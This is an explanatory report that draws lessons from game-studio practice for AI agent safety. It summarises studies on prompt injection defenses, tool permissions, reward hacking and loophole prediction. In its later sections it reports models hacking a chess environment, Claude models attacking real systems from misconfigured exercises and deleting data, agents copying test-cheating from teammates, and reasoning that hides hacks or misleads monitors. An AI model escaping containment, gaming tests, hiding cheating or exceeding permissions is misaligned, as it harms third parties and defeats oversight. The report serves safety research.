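Palumbo's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* reports that the new characters run on a later Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and again use voices from ElevenLabs. According to GameRevolution's *Epic Games Adds Chat-Enabled AI NPCs To Fortnite*, they can also remember details from the current session and trigger events in the game, which is more than Vader did with his voice. A creator who lets a character open a vault will therefore face the same problem as the makers of *Where Winds Meet*.

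Epic wrote the instructions for Vader itself, but creators will write the instructions for these characters. It therefore added a rule for creators, which Epic Games (2026) summarizes. The characters have to follow all existing rules, and creators may not:

- design a character to give medical or mental health guidance;
- design one that plays a romantic partner;
- try to get around Epic's safety systems and content restrictions.

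These prohibitions cover kinds of behavior, so a creator can't avoid them by choosing different words. But they apply to what the creator designs, so if a player asks an ordinary shopkeeper about chest pains and the shopkeeper recommends a treatment, the creator may have broken no rule. Epic has to prevent this with the guardrails it puts on the model.

Valve, which runs Steam, requires less. Since 2024, developers whose games generate content with AI during play have had to tell Valve what guardrails stop the AI from producing anything illegal. This makes developers think about guardrails before release, but describing them doesn't show that they work. A character can also do a studio a good deal of damage without saying anything illegal, as Vader did.

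The law firm Fenwick explains that a studio's liability for scripted dialogue comes mostly from what it chose to include. When a language model generates the dialogue, the studio also has to consider lines that nobody there has read.

### Keeping the conversation inside a written story

Several designs give the model less to decide. Zeng (2026), in *AI Use in Game Design*, compares published systems and recommends combining generated dialogue with a written story. The design has four layers, which would work like this for the castle guard:

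1. A definition of the character fixes who he is, how he talks and what he knows.
2. A memory stores earlier events, so he doesn't greet a thief he arrested yesterday as a stranger.
3. A check compares each reply with the rules of the world, the plot and the safety limits before the player sees it.
4. The studio uses the model selectively. The guard can chat freely about the weather, but writers script the scene in which he betrays the lord.

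The first layer can be a request or a hard limit. If the studio describes the betrayal in the model's instructions and tells it to keep quiet, a clever player may still get the secret out of the guard. The studio can prevent this by leaving the betrayal out of everything the model receives, though the model could still guess the plot. Similarly, a designer can give a planner's action a high cost or remove the action entirely.

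For the third layer, Zeng relies on PANGeA, a research system for role-playing games that checks both what the player types and what the model writes. In its developers' tests, adding the check raised performance to 98% with a small model, Llama-3 (8B), and to 99% with GPT-4. These results are good for a research prototype, but at those rates a game with a million conversations a day would still have thousands of failures daily. Both models are now old, and Zeng didn't run a new test.

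Zeng also uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a game with many endings and no language model, to show that players can strongly influence a story even when writers wrote every line. Another research system, StoryVerse, lies between the two. Its writers specify the main events in abstract form, and simulated characters fill in the rest.

The evidence from players comes mostly from educational games, where language-model characters improved students' motivation and, in one study, their writing. Those characters had narrow tasks, such as helping with an exercise, and Zeng cautions that the results don't show such characters are ready for every kind of story. One of the studies also reported delays, which could lengthen if every reply is checked before the character speaks.

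*Where Winds Meet* already used the fourth layer by limiting free conversation to certain characters. Its trouble with rewards shows that side characters also need limits if they have something to give players.

### Repairing a game that people are playing

Studios usually learn of a fault from player reports, which work well when the fault hurts players. *Elite Dangerous* players filled the forum with complaints and recorded videos of the impossible guns. People who made Vader swear enjoyed it and posted clips to entertain others, so Epic answered them on social media. A player who gets a free reward has a reason not to report it.

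Game logs record what happens whether or not players complain. But Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, says Epic stores neither recordings nor transcripts of conversations with Vader. Epic sees a transcript of his reply only when a player reports it. This protects players' privacy, including children's, but it leaves Epic without past conversations to search for similar failures or to test a fix on.

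Logs may also record the wrong data. GamesRadar+ writes that Blizzard knew at every moment how many players had Corrupted Blood, while Lofgren and Fefferman say that Blizzard wasn't equipped to record the outbreak to research standards. Even an exact count of infected players wouldn't have shown that pets were bringing the disease into the cities.

Once a studio knows about a fault, it can send out a hotfix. Epic announced its first one less than three hours after the first clip of Vader was circulating. Frontier took several days to correct the weapons, and Blizzard took nearly a month to make pets immune. Those repairs took longer partly because the programmers had to find a cause, whereas Epic could start from a widely heard reply. Epic's speed is little evidence that the hotfix prevented similar replies.

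Switching a feature off works even if nobody understands the fault, as long as the studio picks the right feature. Frontier spoiled part of its new expansion by taking the upgrades away from computer-controlled ships, but players were safer while Allen looked for the cause. Frontier didn't restore the upgrades when it corrected the fault, and said only that it might later give a very few of them to the highest-ranked pilots. Epic has narrower switches. A parent can keep Vader from talking to a child, and Vader leaves players who keep provoking him. Blizzard couldn't easily have switched off the pets, because many players relied on them in every fight.

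The studio can also restore an earlier state of the game because it keeps a complete record of the game world, while no such record exists of the real world. A full restoration undoes the damage but also erases whatever else players have achieved since, so studios have reason to prefer a partial one. Frontier returned players' insurance money and let them keep everything they had earned in the meantime. Everstone could in principle take back rewards that players had persuaded its characters to give them, if its logs show who finished the quest. Epic can't undo Vader's slurs, because players had already heard them and posted the clips outside the game.

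## Which game practices also work on general AI agents?

The better evidence on whether game practices work on general agents comes from researchers who tested similar practices on language-model agents and measured the results. Some writers have also urged the builders of general agents to copy game studios, but their arguments rest mostly on analogy and anecdote.

### Who says games hold lessons?

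Shazhaev (2026), in *Collaborative AI Is Already Live in Games. Are AI Builders Paying Attention?*, calls gaming the main research lab for AI that works alongside people. The chief example is *Teammates*, a Ubisoft experiment that put two AI companions into a shooter, where they listen to the player and adapt to their tactics. But the argument is about how studios run a game after release, when they monitor its behavior, issue fixes, and plan for exploits instead of treating them as rare cases. Shazhaev also advises companies to give AI low-risk chores before consequential decisions, much as games introduce easier enemies before the hardest one.

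This is sensible advice, and the part about exploits is supported by *Where Winds Meet*, where players talked characters out of quest rewards. But the article has no data on how well the companions behaved, or on whether any company did better by working like a studio. Shazhaev adds that if players stop having fun or feel cheated, the system is wrong regardless of the metrics. That test is less reliable for general agents, because their users often don't notice when something is wrong.

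SlashGear's *Why Oblivion's NPC Rampage Matters For The Future Of AI Development* treats Bethesda's game as a "small-scale test study" of an AI that has goals but no moral boundaries. It cites characters killing each other for drugs and other items until the game became a bloodbath, but the finished game can't produce the drug killings. The conclusion that a goal without limits has unintended consequences is reasonable, though OpenAI's boat example supports it much better.

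In 2022, Encultured AI, a start-up led by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, planned to build a game that many people enjoy and then let experimental AI systems into it. If a system ruined the fun, by wrecking things in the game or by changing the players' culture in ways they disliked, that would be a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. Such a test is more informative when the AI fails, because an AI that behaves well in the game may only have lacked the opportunity to do harm.

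The company left games for healthcare and now operates as HealthcareAgents. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch explains that he wants to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines. Healthcare developers also have to work out what alignment means in a real product, since their AI must care for people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. Neither reason concerns how players reacted to an AI, so the move isn't evidence for or against testing AI in games.

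### Taking actions away

Removing an action works in a game because a character can affect the world only through the actions on its list. A precondition also needs game data showing whether it is met, such as whether a visitor carries the lord's letter.

A general agent can meet the first condition. A language model only produces text, which changes something in the world when other software turns it into a tool call, such as one that cancels a booking. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey, describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer lists the permitted tools and fixes the form of each request, and software checks every proposed call before running it. But, as with the guard who could pick up any object, the list gives little protection if it includes a tool that can do almost anything, such as one that runs code.

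*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested the closest counterpart to a precondition. In its simulated airline, agents handle customers' requests under a written policy, but the booking software carries out any properly formed command, even one the policy forbids. With a small model, GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left wrong data in the airline's records without an error message. The researchers added four checks that read the records before the agent changes them. One check blocks a cancellation unless the booking's fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. When a check blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

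The share of tasks done correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the test with three times as many attempts produced nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that comparison. The limits made the agents more useful because a forbidden change would have spoiled the task anyway.

Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation check, which intervened 161 times and was right every time. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so a developer has to test the checks as well as the agent. The checks also added little in a simulated shop whose tools already blocked forbidden orders, which is how a game designer would normally build an action.

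The method works here because the airline's records determine whether a customer may cancel. There is no comparable record for checking whether an email is tactful, just as no code can check whether a player has comforted a widow.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules of this kind for many sorts of agent. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the program prompts the user for approval first. Another rule lets a household robot pour water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so that it doesn't pour water on a laptop.

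With rules, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so this result shows only that rules can stop dangers the rule writers foresee. The researchers also showed a language model a tenth of the test cases for a programming agent and had the model write rules. Those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases.

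General agents also read emails and web pages written by strangers, some of whom hide instructions in the text to take control of the agent. This is called prompt injection. A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent it, because an agent that pays bills has to be able to send money, and an attacker can instruct it to send that money to them.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) therefore checks the details of each call. Every call needs its own short-lived permit, which may depend on earlier steps, such as reading the balance before sending money. It also traces where sensitive details came from, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read and not in the user's request or another trusted source. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), one component proposes an action and another approves it. The approval works once,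 and only for the exact command that the approving component saw.

| System | Attacks or dangerous tasks that succeeded | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap with GPT-4o | 45.6% before, 5.1% after | 3.1 points fewer tasks completed |
| AgentCap with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% before, 0% after | 7.2 points fewer tasks completed |
| Jing | 98.3% before, 7.7% after | 11.1% of legitimate actions refused |
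| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% before, 0% after | 4.4 points fewer safe tasks completed |

The rows show that outside checks can stop most of the harm in a test, with moderate drawbacks. *AIRGuard* (2026) reports similar reductions for its own check, from 20.9% to 3.3% with Claude Haiku and from 36.3% to 5.5% with Claude Sonnet. The rows don't show which system is best, since each study used its own attacks and tasks. The AgentCap figures also come from only one of its two benchmarks. On the other, 8.6% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-4o.

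The attacks that got past AgentCap resemble loopholes in games. Some aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tools can't prevent, just as locking a gate in a game doesn't stop a guard from saying it is open. Others used details that weren't marked as sensitive in the policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a separate policy for each kind of application, and they haven't yet tested the defense against attackers who adapt to it.

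Overly strict rules cause trouble too, as Isla found when designers forbade too many behaviors in *Halo 2*. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a language model writes the rules for each task. Progent blocked legitimate calls whose details its rules didn't allow for, and its agents completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also built a program that checks a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that the agent could never delete a customer, because deletion required a permission that the rules forbade combining with deletion.

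### Permissions in name only

An instruction to use as little power as possible works like the cost of an action in a planner, not like a permission. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents could do each task with a modest tool but also had a more powerful one. They often chose the powerful tool, especially after the modest one had temporarily failed, and instructions helped only a little after such failures. The hungry guard makes a similar switch when he steals because there is no work at night.

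A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), combined the instruction with labels showing how powerful each tool was. This raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. The agent can still ignore the labels, so a developer who can't accept that risk has to remove the tool.

Many agents ask their user to approve each action, which resembles a precondition even less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company's research vendor replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that automatically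 reviews commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic review the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But real users behaved similarly. About half of command-line users had written standing permissions, many broad enough to allow practically any command.

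The automatic review relies on a model's judgment, which is sometimes wrong, so it isn't a precondition either. It has still been useful. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the review stopped it.

A sandbox, which is a closed environment for the agent's tools, comes closer to a game character's list of actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. Game designers do this work anyway, because a character can perform only the actions someone has built. But users expect a general agent to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, so each restriction is more likely to get in their way.

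### Giving harm its own limit

Roy and colleagues could limit an agent's time in lava to 1% because the game detects every step into lava and an occasional step did no lasting damage. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a language model, but nothing detects harmful replies automatically, so people had to judge them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that taught an agent in *Bleeding Edge* to pick a jump pad, except that people, rather than a program, compare pairs of replies. But a single comparison combines helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks for help with a crime, detailed instructions are more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so the person choosing the better reply must decide alone how to weigh the two.

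Dai and colleagues separated the questions:

1. Annotators mark a reply as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank pairs of replies for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks, so that harmful replies tend to score above zero and harmless ones below.
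4. The language model trains to increase its reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. A multiplier sets the weight of the cost and adjusts during training, as in the Ubisoft experiments.

The team put a small model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model by hand and added the prompts that worked to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The adjusting multiplier also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weight did, which matches the results from games.

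But the limit in Safe RLHF is looser than the one on lava. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Unlike counts of events, these costs can be negative, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If the limit is zero, nine harmless replies that each score −1 allow one harmful reply that scores +8, since the average is −0.1.

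Several later methods replace the constraint on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against cost as the model generates text.

Other successors change the training. The multiplier can make training unstable, which matters because developers release the final model, not an average over the whole run. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that training converges to a stable final model. SafeDPO skips reinforcement learning and trains directly on labeled examples. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also handle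 images.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses the term "constraint", but it returns to a fixed penalty, while the Ubisoft method adjusts its penalty automatically. A fixed penalty may be good enough for a single requirement, since fixed penalties became hard to set in the Ubisoft experiments only when there were several.

Safe RLHF uses the same mechanism as the constrained game agents, but it limits harm as estimated by a model, whereas the game's limit applies to the event itself. If the cost model overlooks a kind of harm, training does not penalize the language model for it. Sony AI had this problem when its formula for blame excused some collisions and the agents became too aggressive. Dai and colleagues also tested written replies, not agents with tools. To rule out a particular action, a developer still needs a check that runs when the agent tries to take it.

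### Searching for loopholes

Electronic Arts could run 320 agents on a map because failed attempts had almost no consequences and the program could automatically detect some faults, such as a path that left the permitted area. Developers of general agents can also run many attempts in simulation, but faults are harder for them to detect because a trick may earn the same score as a real solution.

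Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added detectable loopholes to a set of text games so that a program can count how often a language model uses them. Electronic Arts also planted faults, but its agent was supposed to use them, so walking through the broken wall counted as success.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how much models exploit loopholes in longer tasks that involve tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so substantially more than the related model DeepSeek-V3. Developers therefore have reason to check a task for loopholes before they train a model on it.

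Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which loophole a model would exploit first. They trained a small language model on math problems and let another language model judge its answers. Such judges accept certain worthless answers as correct. The researchers measured how often the judge accepted each kind of worthless answer and how often the model produced it before training. From these they calculated its exposure:

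exposure = answers per training step × chance that the model produces it × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose the model gives 256 answers per step, and some of them are one of two worthless answers, A and B. It produces A 2% of the time and the judge accepts A 60% of the time, so A earns about 3.1 rewards per step. It produces B 1% of the time and the judge accepts B 90% of the time, so B earns about 2.3. The model should exploit A first, although a test of the judge alone would suggest B.

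The prediction was right in all 12 main runs in which the model began to exploit the judge. The judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right prediction in 6 of those runs, and the model's initial habits alone did so in 2. In 4 more runs, the researchers blocked one kind of worthless answer, as a studio might patch an exploit. The model found another each time, and the prediction was right in 3 of these runs. Fuchs and colleagues used the same tendency in *NHL 26* when they stopped rewarding known shots so that the next agent would look for new ones.

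Lyu and colleagues had to add the worthless answers to the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them on its own. They also started from a list of 14 known kinds. The method can therefore help a developer decide which known loophole to close first, but it would not have found the lagoon exploit that OpenAI reported. It also predicts only which worthless answer takes over first, and in some runs another took over later. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only answer in a batch that gets any reward, so an audit that uses easy problems could miss it.

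Developers also test for harmful actions. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions to see which ones the automatic review of commands would miss. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic improved the review, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved review caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

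EA's testers retry a known exploit after a change to the hockey goalie. The unseen attacks test a repair better because they show whether it also works against similar tricks.

In another test for Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the automatic review on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which matters for an agent that faces thousands of attacks.

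Searching a training task for loopholes is the same practice as searching a game for exploits, because the tester looks for places where the score departs from what the designer wanted. Tests for harmful actions also use repeated attempts and a cycle of repair, but they have no equivalent of a game's map. Gordillo and colleagues could estimate how much of their map the agents had reached, but nobody can say how much of what a general agent will encounter is covered by 72 scenarios.

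## Which game practices fail on general AI agents, and why?

A game character can't leave the game, the program tracks everything it does, and its misbehavior seldom teaches other characters to misbehave. Developers of general agents can't count on any of this, and evidence from 2026 shows what can go wrong as a result. Studios have other advantages. They can reload an earlier state or weaken a character, and they only have to make its reasons look good.

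### Agents that got out

The computer opponent in an ordinary chess game can choose only legal moves, so it can't cheat. An agent that can run commands may also be able to alter the game itself. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won by normal play. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

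In that experiment, the agents stayed on the researchers' computers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a fuller account published in September, added a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

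All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside company, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
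|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that led to the real internet | Published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs, and used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name |
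| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on its target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable by accident, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information |

During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. The original model had clearly written that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

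Anthropic also replayed the incident from the moment before the model committed to uploading the malicious software, and edited what the model had just seen. When the signs of a real internet were stronger, the model mentioned that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

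Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission to attack. When Anthropic added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read data. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

A game designer doesn't have to worry about whether a castle guard knows he is in a game, since the guard can't hurt anyone outside it. Developers train general agents in simulated worlds but then use them in the real one. Anthropic suspects that this training inclines its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a coworker's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was right about the sandbox, but an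 agent with that habit is dangerous when it is wrong. Anthropic found risky or dishonest acts with this excuse in only about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, and it couldn't trace the ticket purchase to a single cause.

The habit also makes test results hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often they would do the same in the real world.

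Isolation can prevent some failures, but it can't be the whole answer for an agent whose job requires the internet. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues for the security company Sophos that the four incidents were failures of containment and that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorized actions.

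### Penalizing the fault that shows

When Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft penalized an agent for standing in lava, the agent could lower the penalty only by staying out of the lava, because the game records where everything is. The developer of a general agent often has no such record and must rely on signs of misbehavior. The most convenient place to look for them is the reasoning that many language models write before they act, since a plan to cheat on a task is often written out there.

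To estimate what happens when training acts directly on that sign, Google analyzed a small training run in which this had happened. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
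| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Suppose it hacked 1,000 tasks at the start, 112 of them silently. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, it would have hacked 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The 61% refers to words, so it probably exaggerates the fall in open hacking.

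In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. Still, it was one small run that Google analyzed afterward, and the model wasn't part of any product.

The same failure can occur in a game when the designer penalizes an indirect sign of bad behavior, as Sony AI did with its formula for blame in collisions. But Sony AI could fall back on penalizing every collision, because the game reports them all. Developers of general agents have no comparable record of every time an agent cheats on a task.

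Training on written reasoning isn't always harmful, and Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions a framework for working out when it is safe. Cheating may also be getting rarer. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is reassuring only if the report counted cheating that doesn't show in the models' written reasoning. By the end of Google's run, a count based on the reasoning would have missed more than a third of the hacks.

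### Correcting one agent at a time

If a castle guard in a game steals bread, the designer can correct that guard and leave the others alone, because they don't learn from him. Language-model agents that work in teams, however, read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether they pick up cheating from it.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to tamper with the tests or write code just to satisfy them, and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

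In teams, the agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
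| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to correct agents one at a time. The reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Other agents can still learn a cheat from the shared file after the reviewer rejects it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would help.

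Even in the first round, when the file was still empty and no teammate's cheat could have influenced them, 33% of team agents cheated. A further experiment traced the cheating to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

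Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. On Vaid's instructions, one agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

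In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning when the file didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat. When the system had accepted it, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A team therefore needs the warning about a faulty test before the system accepts anyone's cheat.

The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is weaker. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating seems to carry over mostly when the agent can still see the earlier conversation, so starting a new one may remove much of the effect.

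Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in teams that companies actually use.

Game characters can affect each other too, as when shopkeepers spread the plague in *World of Warcraft*. But the plague didn't change the shopkeepers' rules of behavior, and making pets immune kept new infections out of the cities. A developer whose agents learn from shared work has to correct the agent that first used the trick, as well as the copies of the trick, the faulty test and the label.

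### No saved game

A studio can reset a server or return what players have lost. Developers of general agents can also undo some damage, such as by restoring a deleted file from a backup or canceling an order before it ships. But they can't take back information that has reached the wrong person, or an action that someone else has already relied on.

Both kinds of damage occurred in the Anthropic incidents. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked might be able to restore the deleted account from a backup. But the model had also downloaded every user's email address and read users' chat histories, which a backup can't undo. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious software in less than an hour, as fast as a good hotfix, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it.

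Whether a low failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. An agent that follows a rule 99% of the time and makes 10,000 decisions a day will break the rule about 100 times a day. In a game, each failure might be a character stepping into lava, and the few players who see it laugh and carry on. But a developer can't sell an agent that sends a customer's medical records to a stranger 100 times a day, even if training met its 1% limit on failures exactly.

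It also limits how developers can learn. A studio can discover an exploit by watching a million players use it, then fix it and refund the losses. For an agent that handles money or private data, the first use of an exploit may already cause the harm.

Online games also have lasting losses and hostile users, though. Players spread the plague on purpose, and others set out to make Darth Vader say slurs, which Epic couldn't take back. Whether something can be undone therefore depends on the particular action rather than on whether it happens in a game. An agent that edits a draft in a program that keeps old versions is in much the same position as a game character, and a game character that talks to children is in some ways more like a general agent. But most of what a game character can do stays inside a world whose state the studio has saved, while people buy a general agent largely to do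 things outside any such world.

### Ability is the product

*DeepCrawl*'s enemies are beatable by design. Making a troublesome game character slower or more easily discouraged is often a good solution, and sometimes improves the game.

Customers of general agents, by contrast, pay for persistence. A programming agent that gives up at the first obstacle is a bad product, so its developer has a reason to train it to keep trying. The runs in the Anthropic incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic lists the willingness to keep going despite possible harm as one of two main faults, along with the biased reading of evidence.

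Anthropic faced this choice when it trained Mythos 5. It designed some early training tasks to teach a model where to stop. In one type, the developers made an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Some weak evidence suggested that such tasks made the model lazy.

Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and one without, and the second also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

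Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. Anthropic also no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness.

So the trade-off may have been smaller than it looked. Newer models support this, since Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 but behaved better in most of the tests. In simulated programming jobs that an agent couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. But when Anthropic was unsure about two versions, it chose the one people would rather use, whereas a game studio can accept a weaker character whenever it is unsure.

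### Reasons for show

When a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* is the last of his squad, he calls for reinforcements, but Orkin's team wrote no code that sends them. The player meets more soldiers farther on, as the level's designers had planned, and assumes they are the reinforcements. The line makes the soldier seem to understand his situation, which is enough for a game.

A general agent's stated reasons matter because people and monitoring programs use them to decide whether to let it continue. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

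Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July, the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

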